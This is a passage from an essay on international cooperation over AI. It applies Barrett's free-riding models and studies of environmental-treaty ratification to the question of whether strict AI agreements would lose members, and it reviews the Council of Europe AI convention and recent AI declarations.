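Rivals can develop those tools together before they agree on any limit. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system. Daley thinks two decades is too long for AI and recommends short rounds of joint tests, which could begin unofficially. Some researchers have started to work together. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with American and Chinese co-authors, examined how the two countries could develop checks that both would trust.

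## Why strict agreements may lose members

Better verification would not persuade every state to join a strict agreement. A government that could see its rivals had stopped might prefer to stay outside and enjoy the extra safety without stopping itself. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett concluded that agreements with no outside enforcer achieve little when many states share a problem.

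### How free riding limits membership

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, models *N* identical states that each choose whether to act, for example by cutting pollution. In the simplest version, acting costs a state *c* and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of *b*. No state gains by acting alone, because *b* is less than *c*, but every state gains if they all act, because *c* is less than *Nb*.

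Each state first decides whether to join an agreement. The members then decide together whether to act, while each outsider decides for itself and does nothing. If *k* members act, each gains *b* from every member's action, including its own, and loses *c* by acting, which leaves it with *kb* − *c*. Members therefore act only if *kb* is at least *c*. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number *k* that meets this condition.

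Suppose there are 100 states, *b* is 1 and *c* is 3.5. Three members would each lose 0.5 by acting, so they would do nothing. Four members would each gain 0.5. If one of the four left, the other three would stop acting and it would get 0 instead of 0.5, so all four stay.

A fifth state would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 as a member, but it already gets 4 as an outsider. If it joined by mistake, it would leave, because the other four would still gain by acting and carry on without it.

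The four members therefore gain 0.5 each and the 96 outsiders gain 4 each, for a total of 386. If all 100 states acted, the total would be 9,650, so the agreement achieves only 4% of the possible gain. The next table shows the results when only the cost of acting changes.

| Cost of acting | Stable number of members | Total gain from the agreement | Total gain if all 100 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 197 | 9,850 |
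| 3.5 | 4 | 386 | 9,650 |
| 50.5 | 51 | 2,525 | 4,950 |
| 99.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Membership rises with cost because more states must join before acting is worthwhile for each member, and a state is less likely to leave if its exit would make the others stop acting. All 100 states in the model join only when there is almost nothing to gain. Barrett concludes that states can cooperate fully on a global problem only if the total gains from cooperation are small. The ozone treaty is not a clear exception, because the United States would have gained by acting alone and so never faced this dilemma.

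Members in this example choose only whether to act. A chapter from FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, describes a version in which they also choose how much to do. Ten states share a pollution problem, and each extra unit of clean-up costs more than the last. Without an agreement, each state cleans up 40 units and gets a payoff of 3,800.

| Members | Clean-up by each member | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
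|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | None outside |

A third state loses nothing by joining, because it gets 4,600 either way. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so membership stops at three. Strictness keeps states out in this case because each new member makes it worthwhile for the group to do more, and members then have to do more to belong.

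*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard models of such agreements typically predict two or three members. Models in which countries differ can produce larger groups, but in one such study the larger groups had to include countries that gained a lot from polluting and suffered little from it. Those countries contributed little, so emissions hardly fell.

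### What a departing state expects the others to do

The 100 states could try to prevent free riding by agreeing that if anyone leaves, everyone stops. A state that left would then get 0 instead of 96.5. Barrett objects that nobody would believe the threat, because diplomats can always renegotiate. After one exit, the other 99 states could still get 95.5 each by continuing, but nothing by stopping.

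The problem remains when states deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose that after one state cheats, the others punish it by not acting for one round while it acts alone to make amends. Each of the others gets 1 in that round. If they instead forgave it and every state acted, each would get *N* − 3.5, where *N* is the number of states. They would therefore carry out the punishment only if *N* were no more than 4.5, so full cooperation can again include at most four states.

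Barrett finds the same limit even when he assumes that states always keep their promises. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that states comply easily because their treaties require little. Weak enforcement may partly explain why treaties require so little, but Barrett's result suggests that states' freedom not to join could also be a reason.

The prediction of small membership assumes that each state expects the others to stay if it leaves. Grabisch and colleagues contrast Barrett's approach with theories in which any exit destroys the whole agreement, so every state joins. They also describe a middle position, in which a state considers whether its exit would lead to others. In the 100-state example, a member of an eight-state agreement gets 4.5. If it expects others to follow it out until only four members remain, it expects to get 4 by leaving, so it stays. The same reasoning supports agreements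 of 12, 16 and so on, up to all 100 states.

### Broad and shallow, or narrow and deep

States could also form an agreement that has more members but asks less of each. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett compares a treaty that is "narrow but deep" with one that is "broad but shallow". Suppose all 100 states did 5% of what the four members do in the narrow agreement. Each would give up 0.175 and receive 5, for a net gain of 4.825. That is more than the narrow agreement gives its members (0.5 each) or the states outside it (4 each).

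A state would gain only 0.125 by leaving the shallow agreement while the others carried on, compared with 2.5 if everyone were acting in full. A smaller punishment is therefore enough to deter it from leaving, and the other members are more likely to carry that out. But the standard theory would still not support this agreement, because the 99 remaining states would prefer to continue. Barrett's *Consensus Treaties* somewhat relaxes the theory's assumption about rational behaviour and finds that countries will then often do better with a broad treaty.

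Members of a broad treaty still free ride by each doing too little, and in the example the states forgo 95% of the possible gain. Barrett thinks a broad treaty is most attractive where the total cost of solving a problem falls as more countries take part, as with climate change.

Climate treaties show the trade-off between keeping members and setting strict rules. According to Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), all but four states had joined the 1992 framework convention and compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require any state to cut emissions. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb before they would ratify. The other states agreed, which kept both countries in the treaty but weakened it. Only statistical tests on many treaties can show how common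 such concessions are.

VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* says climate talks have regularly confirmed Barrett's prediction that agreements would be either broad and shallow or narrow and deep. In the model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, however, a small group can gain members if those in it cooperate only partially, although broad, shallow agreements do not last as long as narrow, deep ones.

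A shallow agreement may be much less useful for AI than for pollution. Small cuts in emissions by many countries add up, but if every country trained its largest models with 5% less compute, the danger would probably be almost the same.

### When members can accept different obligations

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that adding members weakens an agreement only if all of them must accept the same obligations. Gilligan illustrates the usual view, that larger agreements are weaker, with a simplified version of a model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. Eleven states are ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution. Those that join vote on a single limit, and the middle member's choice wins. If all eleven join, the sixth state decides. If only the five most willing join, the third decides, and it wants a stricter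 limit.

A strict agreement need not lose members if each state can have its own limit. Suppose two keen states have agreed on deep cuts in pollution and want a reluctant third to join. The third wants freedom for its own factories but would rather have clean neighbours, so it needs a looser limit only for itself, and letting the first two pollute more would not attract it.

Gilligan works through a case with five states. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2. State 1 proposes the terms.

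| | State 1 | States 2, 3 and 4 (each) | State 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without State 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
| Treaty with State 5 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

When the reluctant state joins, the other three make deeper cuts because its reduction makes the treaty more valuable to them. State 1 uses some of the gain to cut slightly less, but total pollution still falls.

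State 5 would be better off outside the treaty, though, with a payoff of −0.55 if the other four sign without it and −0.74 if it joins. It joins in the model only because Gilligan assumes that one refusal by an invited state blocks the treaty while bargaining continues. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. The argument shows that a reluctant member need not weaken the rules for the others, but it does not solve Barrett's problem of getting that member to join.

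A single rule matters more in some agreements than in others. Countries that share a currency have one money supply, so the founders of the euro set strict conditions for entry. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, by contrast, let countries keep different tariffs. It began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60% of the world's market economies, and soon admitted India, which was highly protectionist. But members could deny their lower tariffs to outsiders, which gave states a reason to join that a pollution treaty lacks.

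An AI agreement could set different terms for some states more easily than for others. A state with no frontier developer could promise not to host large training runs, while the leading states accepted limits on their own runs. It would be much harder to give two close rivals different limits, because the one with the looser limit might pull ahead. If the danger came mainly from the most capable system, the loosest limit would also determine how safe everyone was.

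Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single agreement offers every state the same terms regardless of its costs, while separate two-state deals can be tailored to each case but require many more negotiations. Twenty states would need 190 deals to cover every pair.

### How penalties can deter honest states

A heavy penalty for cheating makes an agreement stricter, but it can also harm states that comply if other members punish them by mistake.

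A simple model of AI developers, which also works for states, compares three choices: join and comply, join and cheat, or stay out. In its example, with the numbers multiplied by 100, staying out is worth 0 and membership is worth 48, but complying subtracts 20. A member that cheats avoids that loss and gains another 35, but loses 10 by hiding the violation. It has a 50% chance of being punished, while a member that complies has a 6% chance of being wrongly punished.

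If the penalty is *F*, complying is worth 28 − 0.06*F* and cheating is worth 73 − 0.5*F*. Complying is better than cheating if *F* is above 102, and joining is worthwhile if *F* is below 467. The range of penalties that meets both conditions shrinks as mistakes become more common.

| Chance of punishing a member that complies | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Largest penalty an honest state would accept |
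|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | No limit |
| 6% | 102 | 467 |
| 12% | 118 | 233 |
| 20% | 150 | 140 |

At 20%, any penalty large enough to stop cheating would keep honest states out. Better evidence helps catch more cheats and clear more honest members, while harsher penalties only deter cheating.

The model understates the incentive to free ride because it assumes that outsiders gain nothing from the members' restraint. If staying out were worth 15, the largest acceptable penalty at a 6% error rate would fall from 467 to 217. At a 12% error rate, no penalty would both deter cheating and be acceptable to an honest state. Membership is also worth less when few others belong. Its value of 48 is based on the agreement covering 60% of frontier AI capacity. At 30% coverage, membership would be worth 24 and an honest state would accept a penalty of at most 67, which is too small to deter cheating.

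A developer might pay a fine or lose its licence, while a state might lose access to chips or see its rivals restart their programmes. A mistaken restart could end the agreement, so false alarms like those in Kimpson's experiment are another reason to agree beforehand on how to investigate alarms.

### How many members an AI agreement needs

Barrett's theory gives more reason for hope with two states than with 100. An earlier example of a prisoner's dilemma between two AI powers, in which each got 3 if both showed restraint and 2 if both raced, is the same model with *b* at 2 and *c* at 3. Two members are enough to make restraint worthwhile, and neither can leave and expect the other to keep restraining itself. The remaining problem is secret cheating, which Barrett sets aside by assuming that each state can see what the others do.

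Few states can build frontier AI, so a strict agreement could begin with few members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft text with notes, proposes a coalition in which the United States and China would verify compliance in parallel. According to the notes, no agreement would be viable without both.

But an outsider can do more harm in AI than in Barrett's model, where the members' efforts keep their value whatever outsiders do. Suppose the two members stop development while a third state, 18 months behind them, continues at full speed. The third state would catch up in about 18 months, though it might take longer if it had been learning from the leaders, as the follower does in Gan's model. The members would eventually have to stop it, persuade it to join or resume development themselves.

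The third state's choice depends on whether it mainly fears a catastrophe or hopes to win. Suppose a halt by all three is worth 10 to it, and going ahead alone carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, which is worth 0. If success would be worth 12, going ahead is worth 9 on average, so the state is better off joining. If success would be worth 16, going ahead is worth 12 on average, so the state stays out.

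*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes the hopeful case, in which a few large countries must all act to avoid a catastrophe. They are then in a coordination game, because none of them can stay out and still be safe. But in the climate model of *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), the threat of a tipping point increases free riding and shrinks the group of countries that cooperate.

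States could choose among three broad kinds of membership.

| Members | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Only two governments must agree, and they control the leading developers | Other states can catch up, and companies can move abroad |
| All states with frontier developers or key chip suppliers | Members can also slow outsiders by controlling new chips | Suppliers lose sales, and any one of them can weaken the controls |
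| All states | Developers have nowhere to move | Negotiations are slow, and a single rule for everyone would probably be weak |

An agreement between the two powers could be the strictest and would be most useful for a short pause or as a first step. For a longer agreement, the chip suppliers matter because they can restrain a state that refuses to join. If they sold advanced chips only to members, an outsider would have to rely on the chips it already had, smuggle more in or build its own industry. Restricting sales this way would also make membership more valuable.

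The supply chain includes Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies would give up sales to protect everyone. Taiwan also poses a legal problem, because China claims the island and would probably refuse to accept its government as a party to a treaty. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, which is a partial precedent, but an AI agreement might have to cover Taiwan's factories through a less formal arrangement.

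A universal agreement might be easier to reach than Barrett's 100-state example suggests, because most states would only have to promise not to host frontier training, and the stricter duties would apply to the few that already host it. That promise would matter more as better algorithms increased the number of states that could pose a danger from outside the agreement.

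## What treaty records show about strict terms and membership

Barrett's model predicts that strict agreements on shared problems will have few members unless there is little to gain from cooperating. Researchers have compared this prediction with the treaties states have joined. Most have used environmental treaties, because there are more than 3,000 of them and good records of who ratified them.

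### A test on 211 environmental treaties

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, counted how many states had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. The counts ranged from 1 to 180. All of the treaties were open to every state, so limits on who could join do not explain the differences in membership.

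The researchers then read the treaties and recorded which terms each one contained. They counted a treaty's obligations as precise if it set a numerical target, such as a percentage cut in emissions. They also looked for monitoring, enforcement, procedures for settling disputes, financial or technical assistance, and a secretariat. They recorded each term only as present or absent, because finer categories fitted few treaties and made the classifications unreliable.

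They expected precise obligations, monitoring and enforcement to put states off, because these terms are costly and limit a government's freedom. They expected the other terms to attract members. To separate the effects, they used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than a simpler model would allow. In this model:

expected ratifications = years open × e^(*a* + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …)

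Each *x* is 1 if the treaty has a particular term and 0 if it does not, so having the term multiplies the expected number of ratifications by e^*β*. For precise obligations, *β* is −0.356 and the multiplier is 0.70, or 30% fewer expected ratifications. The model also accounts for a treaty's subject and whether it protects something that all states share. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors.

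| Term in the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Assistance for any member | +79% | +21% to +165% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | +362% to +1,111% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | −56% to −3% |

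Numerical targets discouraged states from joining, but assistance for developing countries had a much larger, positive effect. The model predicts 64 ratifications for the Kyoto Protocol. It would predict about 91 without the numerical targets and only about nine without the assistance. The prediction of 64 is not very accurate, since the study's data show 109 actual ratifications.

Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments "do not necessarily need to water down global treaties" to gain members. That is a reasonable reading of the results for monitoring and enforcement, but the ranges are wide enough that either term could reduce membership by a fifth. They also accept that many of these provisions may not be applied in practice, in which case states would have had no reason to fear them.

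The secretariat result surprised the researchers. They suggest that treaties with their own secretariats are more ambitious and therefore more burdensome, which would support the idea that stricter terms reduce membership.

### Why the text can hide how much a treaty asks

A numerical target makes a treaty precise, but the treaty is strict only if states have to change what they do to meet it. Russia's Kyoto target was precise but required no cuts. The study classifies Kyoto as having precise obligations, yet most of its members had no emissions limit. A developing country that ratified Kyoto is therefore counted as joining a strict treaty, even though the terms it accepted were lenient. Barros Leal Farias and Roger (2023), in *Differentiation in Environmental Treaty Making*, argue that researchers have done too little to measure such special treatment for developing countries.

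High compliance can be misleading for a similar reason. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* replies to scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties without much enforcement, and who concluded that violations were mostly accidents that called for help rather than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom compare this reasoning to that of a school official who judges an orchestra by counting wrong notes at concerts. When the orchestra loses three quarters of its rehearsals and still plays as accurately as before, the official decides that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

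A model of a tariff agreement shows why stricter treaties need more enforcement. Two states each charge a 100% tariff and consider cutting it by the same amount. A 5% cut holds if each state would punish cheating for two periods. Larger cuts make cheating more tempting, so the punishment must last longer. If the cut exceeds about 37%, even a permanent return to high tariffs would not deter cheating.

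Some arms control treaties required little change from what states would have done anyway. The 1972 SALT I agreement froze missile launchers at the number that the United States and the Soviet Union already had or were building. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let their nuclear weapons increase by 50–70%. START I later cut warheads by about 40%, but the Soviet Union was falling apart by then, so it is hard to know what it would have done without a treaty.

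The Washington naval treaty required more of its members and had more violations. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over a 33,000-ton limit, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than announced. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that vague wording can't explain breaches like these.

Stronger enforcement seems to have worked for oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged three to 30 times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to install separate tanks for ballast water and let ports detain ships that lacked a certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, and nearly all owners installed the tanks. Enforcement may not be the only reason, because the new rule was also easier to check. An inspector can see a tank in port but not a discharge in mid-ocean.

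Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suspected that states might have to choose between a strict agreement and one with many members, but said they did not know whether the trade-off was real. The later test on 211 treaties partly answers that question.

### How negotiators' choices distort the comparison

Treaty records only partly show how strict terms affect membership, because negotiators choose a treaty's terms with its likely members in mind. Suppose that inspections always deter 30 states. Negotiators include them in treaties that 150 states would otherwise join, but leave them out when the subject is more sensitive and only 120 states would join even without inspections. Both kinds of treaty end up with 120 members, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that inspections deter no states.

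Bernauer and colleagues offer two replies to this problem. First, some treaties have very few members and others have nearly every state, whereas all would have similar numbers if negotiators wrote every treaty to suit every state. Second, the main results hold for rich and poor states, large and small ones, and democracies and autocracies. These replies show that negotiators do not anticipate every objection, and that powerful states did not simply write the terms to suit themselves. But the comparison in the example would still be misleading if negotiators often guessed wrong but tended to put inspections in the more popular treaties.

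The researchers acknowledge that they probably underestimate how much precise obligations deter states from ratifying, and that they may also underestimate the effect of monitoring and enforcement. They consider it impossible to correct for this, because they would need to find, for each of eight treaty terms, a factor that made negotiators more likely to include the term but did not otherwise affect ratification.

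The large effect of assistance may be overstated for the same reason. Negotiators are most likely to offer money when a treaty needs many poor countries to join, and such treaties would probably have many members even without the money.

The data also leave out every treaty that negotiators abandoned. If governments gave up because they could not agree on inspections, that failure is missing from the evidence on whether inspections drive states away. Bernauer and colleagues accept that a trade-off between strictness and membership may exist during negotiations. That is the stage that matters for AI, because the United States and China have not yet negotiated a text with strict limits that either could ratify.

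### Newer studies of ratification

Later studies disagree about how much strict terms matter. *The Participation Dilemma*, by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, surveys this research and finds it patchy. For instance, a 2012 study of 55 agreements found that those with precise targets had more ratifications, perhaps because the targets made other states' promises more believable. The larger study found the opposite a year later.

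In *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, Spilker and Koubi examined the decisions of 162 countries on 220 treaties. Stricter treaties were less likely to be ratified, and countries whose parliaments needed more than a simple majority were less likely to ratify. This fits the difficulty American presidents have in getting 67 Senate votes.

The survey concludes that stricter agreements discourage states from joining, but some terms, including monitoring and assistance, can make a treaty more effective without reducing membership. The evidence for the second point comes largely from Bernauer and colleagues, so it has the same weaknesses as their work.

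Group size also seems to matter. Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab (2023), in *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements*, found that states were about two and a half times more likely to ratify regional agreements than global ones. This may be because neighbours agree more easily or because they choose easier problems. The study also found that environmental lobbying made ratification more likely, while industrial lobbying had no statistically significant effect. But industry groups fought hard against Kyoto in the United States, so an average over many treaties may be a poor guide to the few that threaten a powerful industry.

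*Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) examined rules that keep a treaty from taking effect until enough states have joined. These rules address a government's fear that it will restrain itself while others do not.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Ratification counts do not show whether a treaty achieved anything. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises a review of that question, which they published with colleagues in 2022. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties. Only about 82 reported enough detail for the team to combine their results, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Poirier.

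Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The review found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and the sea, or security. In those five fields, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature associated with better results. Arrangements for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such association. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

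Treaties negotiated by more states tended to have weaker effects. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiators who need everyone's agreement gradually weaken the text to accommodate more countries. If so, this trade-off between membership and strictness would not show up in ratification data, because it happens before there is a treaty to ratify.

However, the review's title, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, is stronger than its evidence. Failing to find an effect does not prove there was none, especially when the studies are few and of uneven quality. The team also converted each result into a Z-statistic so that they could combine outcomes as different as child labour and pollution. A Z-statistic measures how clearly a study shows an effect, which depends partly on how much data the study has. The review is therefore a poor guide to how much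 good a treaty did.

The link with enforcement could also arise because states that accept sanctions already intended to comply. Neither the review nor the ratification study followed the same provisions from ratification through to results, so together they don't show that negotiators can add enforcement and get better results without losing members. The provisions that drive away no members may be the ones too weak to change anything.

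### From Kyoto to Paris

More than 190 parties eventually joined the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, but fewer than 40 had binding targets. The United States never ratified it, and Canada ratified it but then let its emissions rise far above its target.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a state that missed its emissions target for 2008–2012 had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a penalty of 30% of the shortfall. Canada announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw, and its environment minister said that staying in would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the first period ended, and Canada never faced the penalty. In ratification data that stop in 2006, Canada appears as a member of a strict treaty with enforcement.

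All 36 states that still had targets at the end of the first period complied, although nine had to buy permits or credits from elsewhere. This count leaves out the United States and Canada, and some of the targets were very easy to meet. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but refused targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that set those targets entered into force on the last day of 2020.

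Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own pledge but must follow binding procedures, an arrangement that Open Government Partnership (2023) calls a "middle ground". A country must submit a new pledge every five years and report on its progress, but missing the pledge breaks no legal obligation. By 2025, every party to the 1992 climate convention except Iran, Libya and Yemen had joined the agreement.

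Countries' pledges fall short of the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3–2.5°C this century if countries carried out their pledges in full, and by 2.8°C under existing policies. The pledges would cut emissions in 2035 by about 15% from their 2019 level, but limiting warming to 2°C requires a cut of 35%, and limiting it to 1.5°C requires 55%. Both estimates are still lower than the 3–3.5°C expected when governments adopted the agreement. Cheaper solar power and batteries explain some of that improvement, and nobody can say exactly how much the agreement contributed.

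The Paris Agreement's softer terms did not keep the United States in it. The country left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 under President Biden, and left again on 27 January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered its withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, which requires no state to cut emissions. The cost of complying can't fully explain these exits, because the United States had chosen its own pledge and faced no penalty for missing it. A government may reject even an undemanding agreement because it opposes the agreement's purpose.

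### What the records suggest about AI

Most of these treaties limit pollution, fishing or trade barriers, and few limit a source of military power. This makes the reassuring result about monitoring especially hard to apply to AI. In environmental monitoring, governments often report their own emissions or catches. Inspectors in a data centre might learn what a rival's armed forces were doing, so a state that accepts self-reporting could easily refuse inspections.

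In the data, assistance had the largest effect on membership and mattered most to the poorest countries. It may do little to attract the two most important states, the United States and China, because neither would halt frontier training in return for technical aid. Help with AI might persuade states without frontier developers to promise not to host large training runs.

Counting members also treats every state as equal, so an AI treaty could look like a success in this kind of study even if neither the United States nor China joined. A strict AI agreement would most likely be between two countries, but the review of treaty effects considered only treaties among more than two, so the averages leave out SALT, START and the INF Treaty.

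The arms control cases are closer to AI, but there are too few for statistical analysis. They support the warning that states may comply with a treaty because it requires little of them. If the United States and China agreed to cap training runs at a level neither planned to reach within three years, both would comply at first without any enforcement. Their early compliance would not show whether they would still comply once the cap began to limit their training runs.

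The finding that numerical targets discourage states from joining may apply more directly to AI agreements, since a compute cap is a numerical target. To avoid this problem, governments could let each state set its own cap, as the Paris Agreement lets each state set its own emissions target. But a leading state could then choose a cap above its current plans, leaving everyone exposed to whatever it built. The Paris Agreement's procedures might be more useful than its pledges, because a binding duty to declare plans at fixed intervals could give rivals some warning, even if each state still decided how much compute to use for training.

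## Which states have joined which AI agreements

As of December 2026, no AI agreement required its members to declare their plans for training AI or to limit that training. The table lists twelve agreements made since 2023, leaving out arrangements between two states, such as the US–China channel for AI incidents. Some of the member counts are approximate because governments sometimes join a declaration later.

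| Agreement | Members | Notable absentees | Legal force | Main duty | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action on military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60, including the US and China | Russia | None | Use military AI responsibly | None |
| US Political Declaration on military AI, February 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | China, Russia | None | Test military AI and have senior officials oversee it | None |
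| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Russia | None | Study the risks of frontier AI together | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US | China | None | Work towards thresholds for severe risk | None |
| Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60, including the US | China, Russia | None | Assess risks and keep humans involved | None |
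| Council of Europe AI convention, open since September 2024 | 20 states and the EU have signed, but only the EU is a party | China, India, Russia | Binding once in force | Keep AI consistent with human rights | Reports to the other parties |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | About 60, including China | US, UK | None | Make AI inclusive and sustainable | None |
| Pathways to Action on military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | US, China | None | Keep humans responsible for AI weapons | None |
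| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | At least 88 countries and organisations, including the US and China | No leading AI state | None | Cooperate on access, skills and trustworthy AI | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 signatories, later reported as 38 founding members, including China | US | A treaty awaiting members' approval | Cooperate on AI and its governance | None reported |
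| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | The US and nine named partners | China, Taiwan, the Netherlands | None | Coordinate AI supply chains | None reported |
| UN decision on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Parties to a weapons convention, including the US, China and Russia | Iran, North Korea | Undecided | Draft rules within two years | Undecided |

The United States took part in nine of the twelve agreements and China in six. Only four included both countries: The Hague, Bletchley, New Delhi and the UN decision. None of those four created a legal duty to restrain AI.

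### How negotiators loosened the Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, and its negotiators openly weighed strict rules against having more members. Hoxtell (2025) reconstructed the talks in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* from seven interviews, most of them with participants.

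The preference for many members influenced the treaty's form before the talks began. In 2020 a preparatory committee compared a detailed convention with a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and lets each state decide how to carry them out. Stoyanova (2025) explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the committee thought detailed rules might be premature and might obstruct innovation. It also expected states to be more willing to bind themselves to a framework.

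Serious negotiation started in spring 2023. The United States and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's members, dominated the talks, although the United States was only an observer and had no vote. Many EU governments, including Germany and France, thought that attracting many members mattered more than an ambitious text. They gave up little, because the EU was about to adopt its own AI Act, which would bind companies in Europe whatever the treaty required.

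American negotiators had no comparable law to rely on because Congress was still debating AI. President Biden's administration could direct federal agencies but had little authority over private companies, so it insisted that the treaty bind only governments and companies working for them. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) described an American proposal to let each country decide whether to extend the treaty to its other companies. A treaty's rules usually apply unless a state opts out, but under this proposal states would opt in, which would spare a government the embarrassment of publicly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

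By early 2024 the talks had reached a stalemate over private companies, according to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies.

The compromise gave those five countries most of what they wanted. Article 3 of the final text, published in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), requires a party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". These companies are not completely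 exempt, but governments have wide freedom to decide which measures are appropriate. At the Commission's insistence, each government must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

The United States wanted the treaty to be stricter on national security than the EU did. Its officials argued that the rules should cover security agencies, partly so that a government that disrespects human rights, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on those agencies. But EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility and had insisted on excluding it from the AI Act. They gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty, and the United States gave way.

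Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* reports that the Commission also demanded exemptions for law enforcement and for research and development.

The research exemption matters most for frontier AI, though Hoxtell describes it as a minor dispute. The convention does not apply to research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a company could train a far more capable model in its own data centre without coming under most of the convention. Parties must still exchange useful information about risks that arise in research, but only "as appropriate".

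The Council of Europe's treaty still requires governments to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, a duty that civil society groups helped to secure. Governments must also give people affected by an AI system a way to complain, and must consider whether to ban certain uses. Each party reports on its measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Council of Europe expects a conference of the parties to review how well governments carry out the treaty, but the conference will have no power to send inspectors or impose penalties.

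Industry's behaviour suggests that the treaty requires little of companies. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the companies represented at the talks, but industry attendance fell considerably after negotiators released a consolidated draft in July 2023. American companies expected no new regulation from the treaty, and companies in Europe would have to comply with the AI Act anyway. Industry groups fought much harder against the Kyoto Protocol, which could have imposed real costs on companies.

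Stoyanova agrees that negotiators lowered the level of protection but argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weak. Courts could use the convention's principles to develop human rights law. That could make the convention stricter over time in Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights can hear cases against member states. The effect would be smaller in the United States, Canada and Japan, which are outside that court's jurisdiction.

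### Who signed the convention and who ratified it

All five countries that had threatened to stay out of the convention signed it. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed on the opening day, 5 September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists the EU and 20 states as signatories. Fifteen of those states belong to the Council of Europe. The other five are the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Uruguay.

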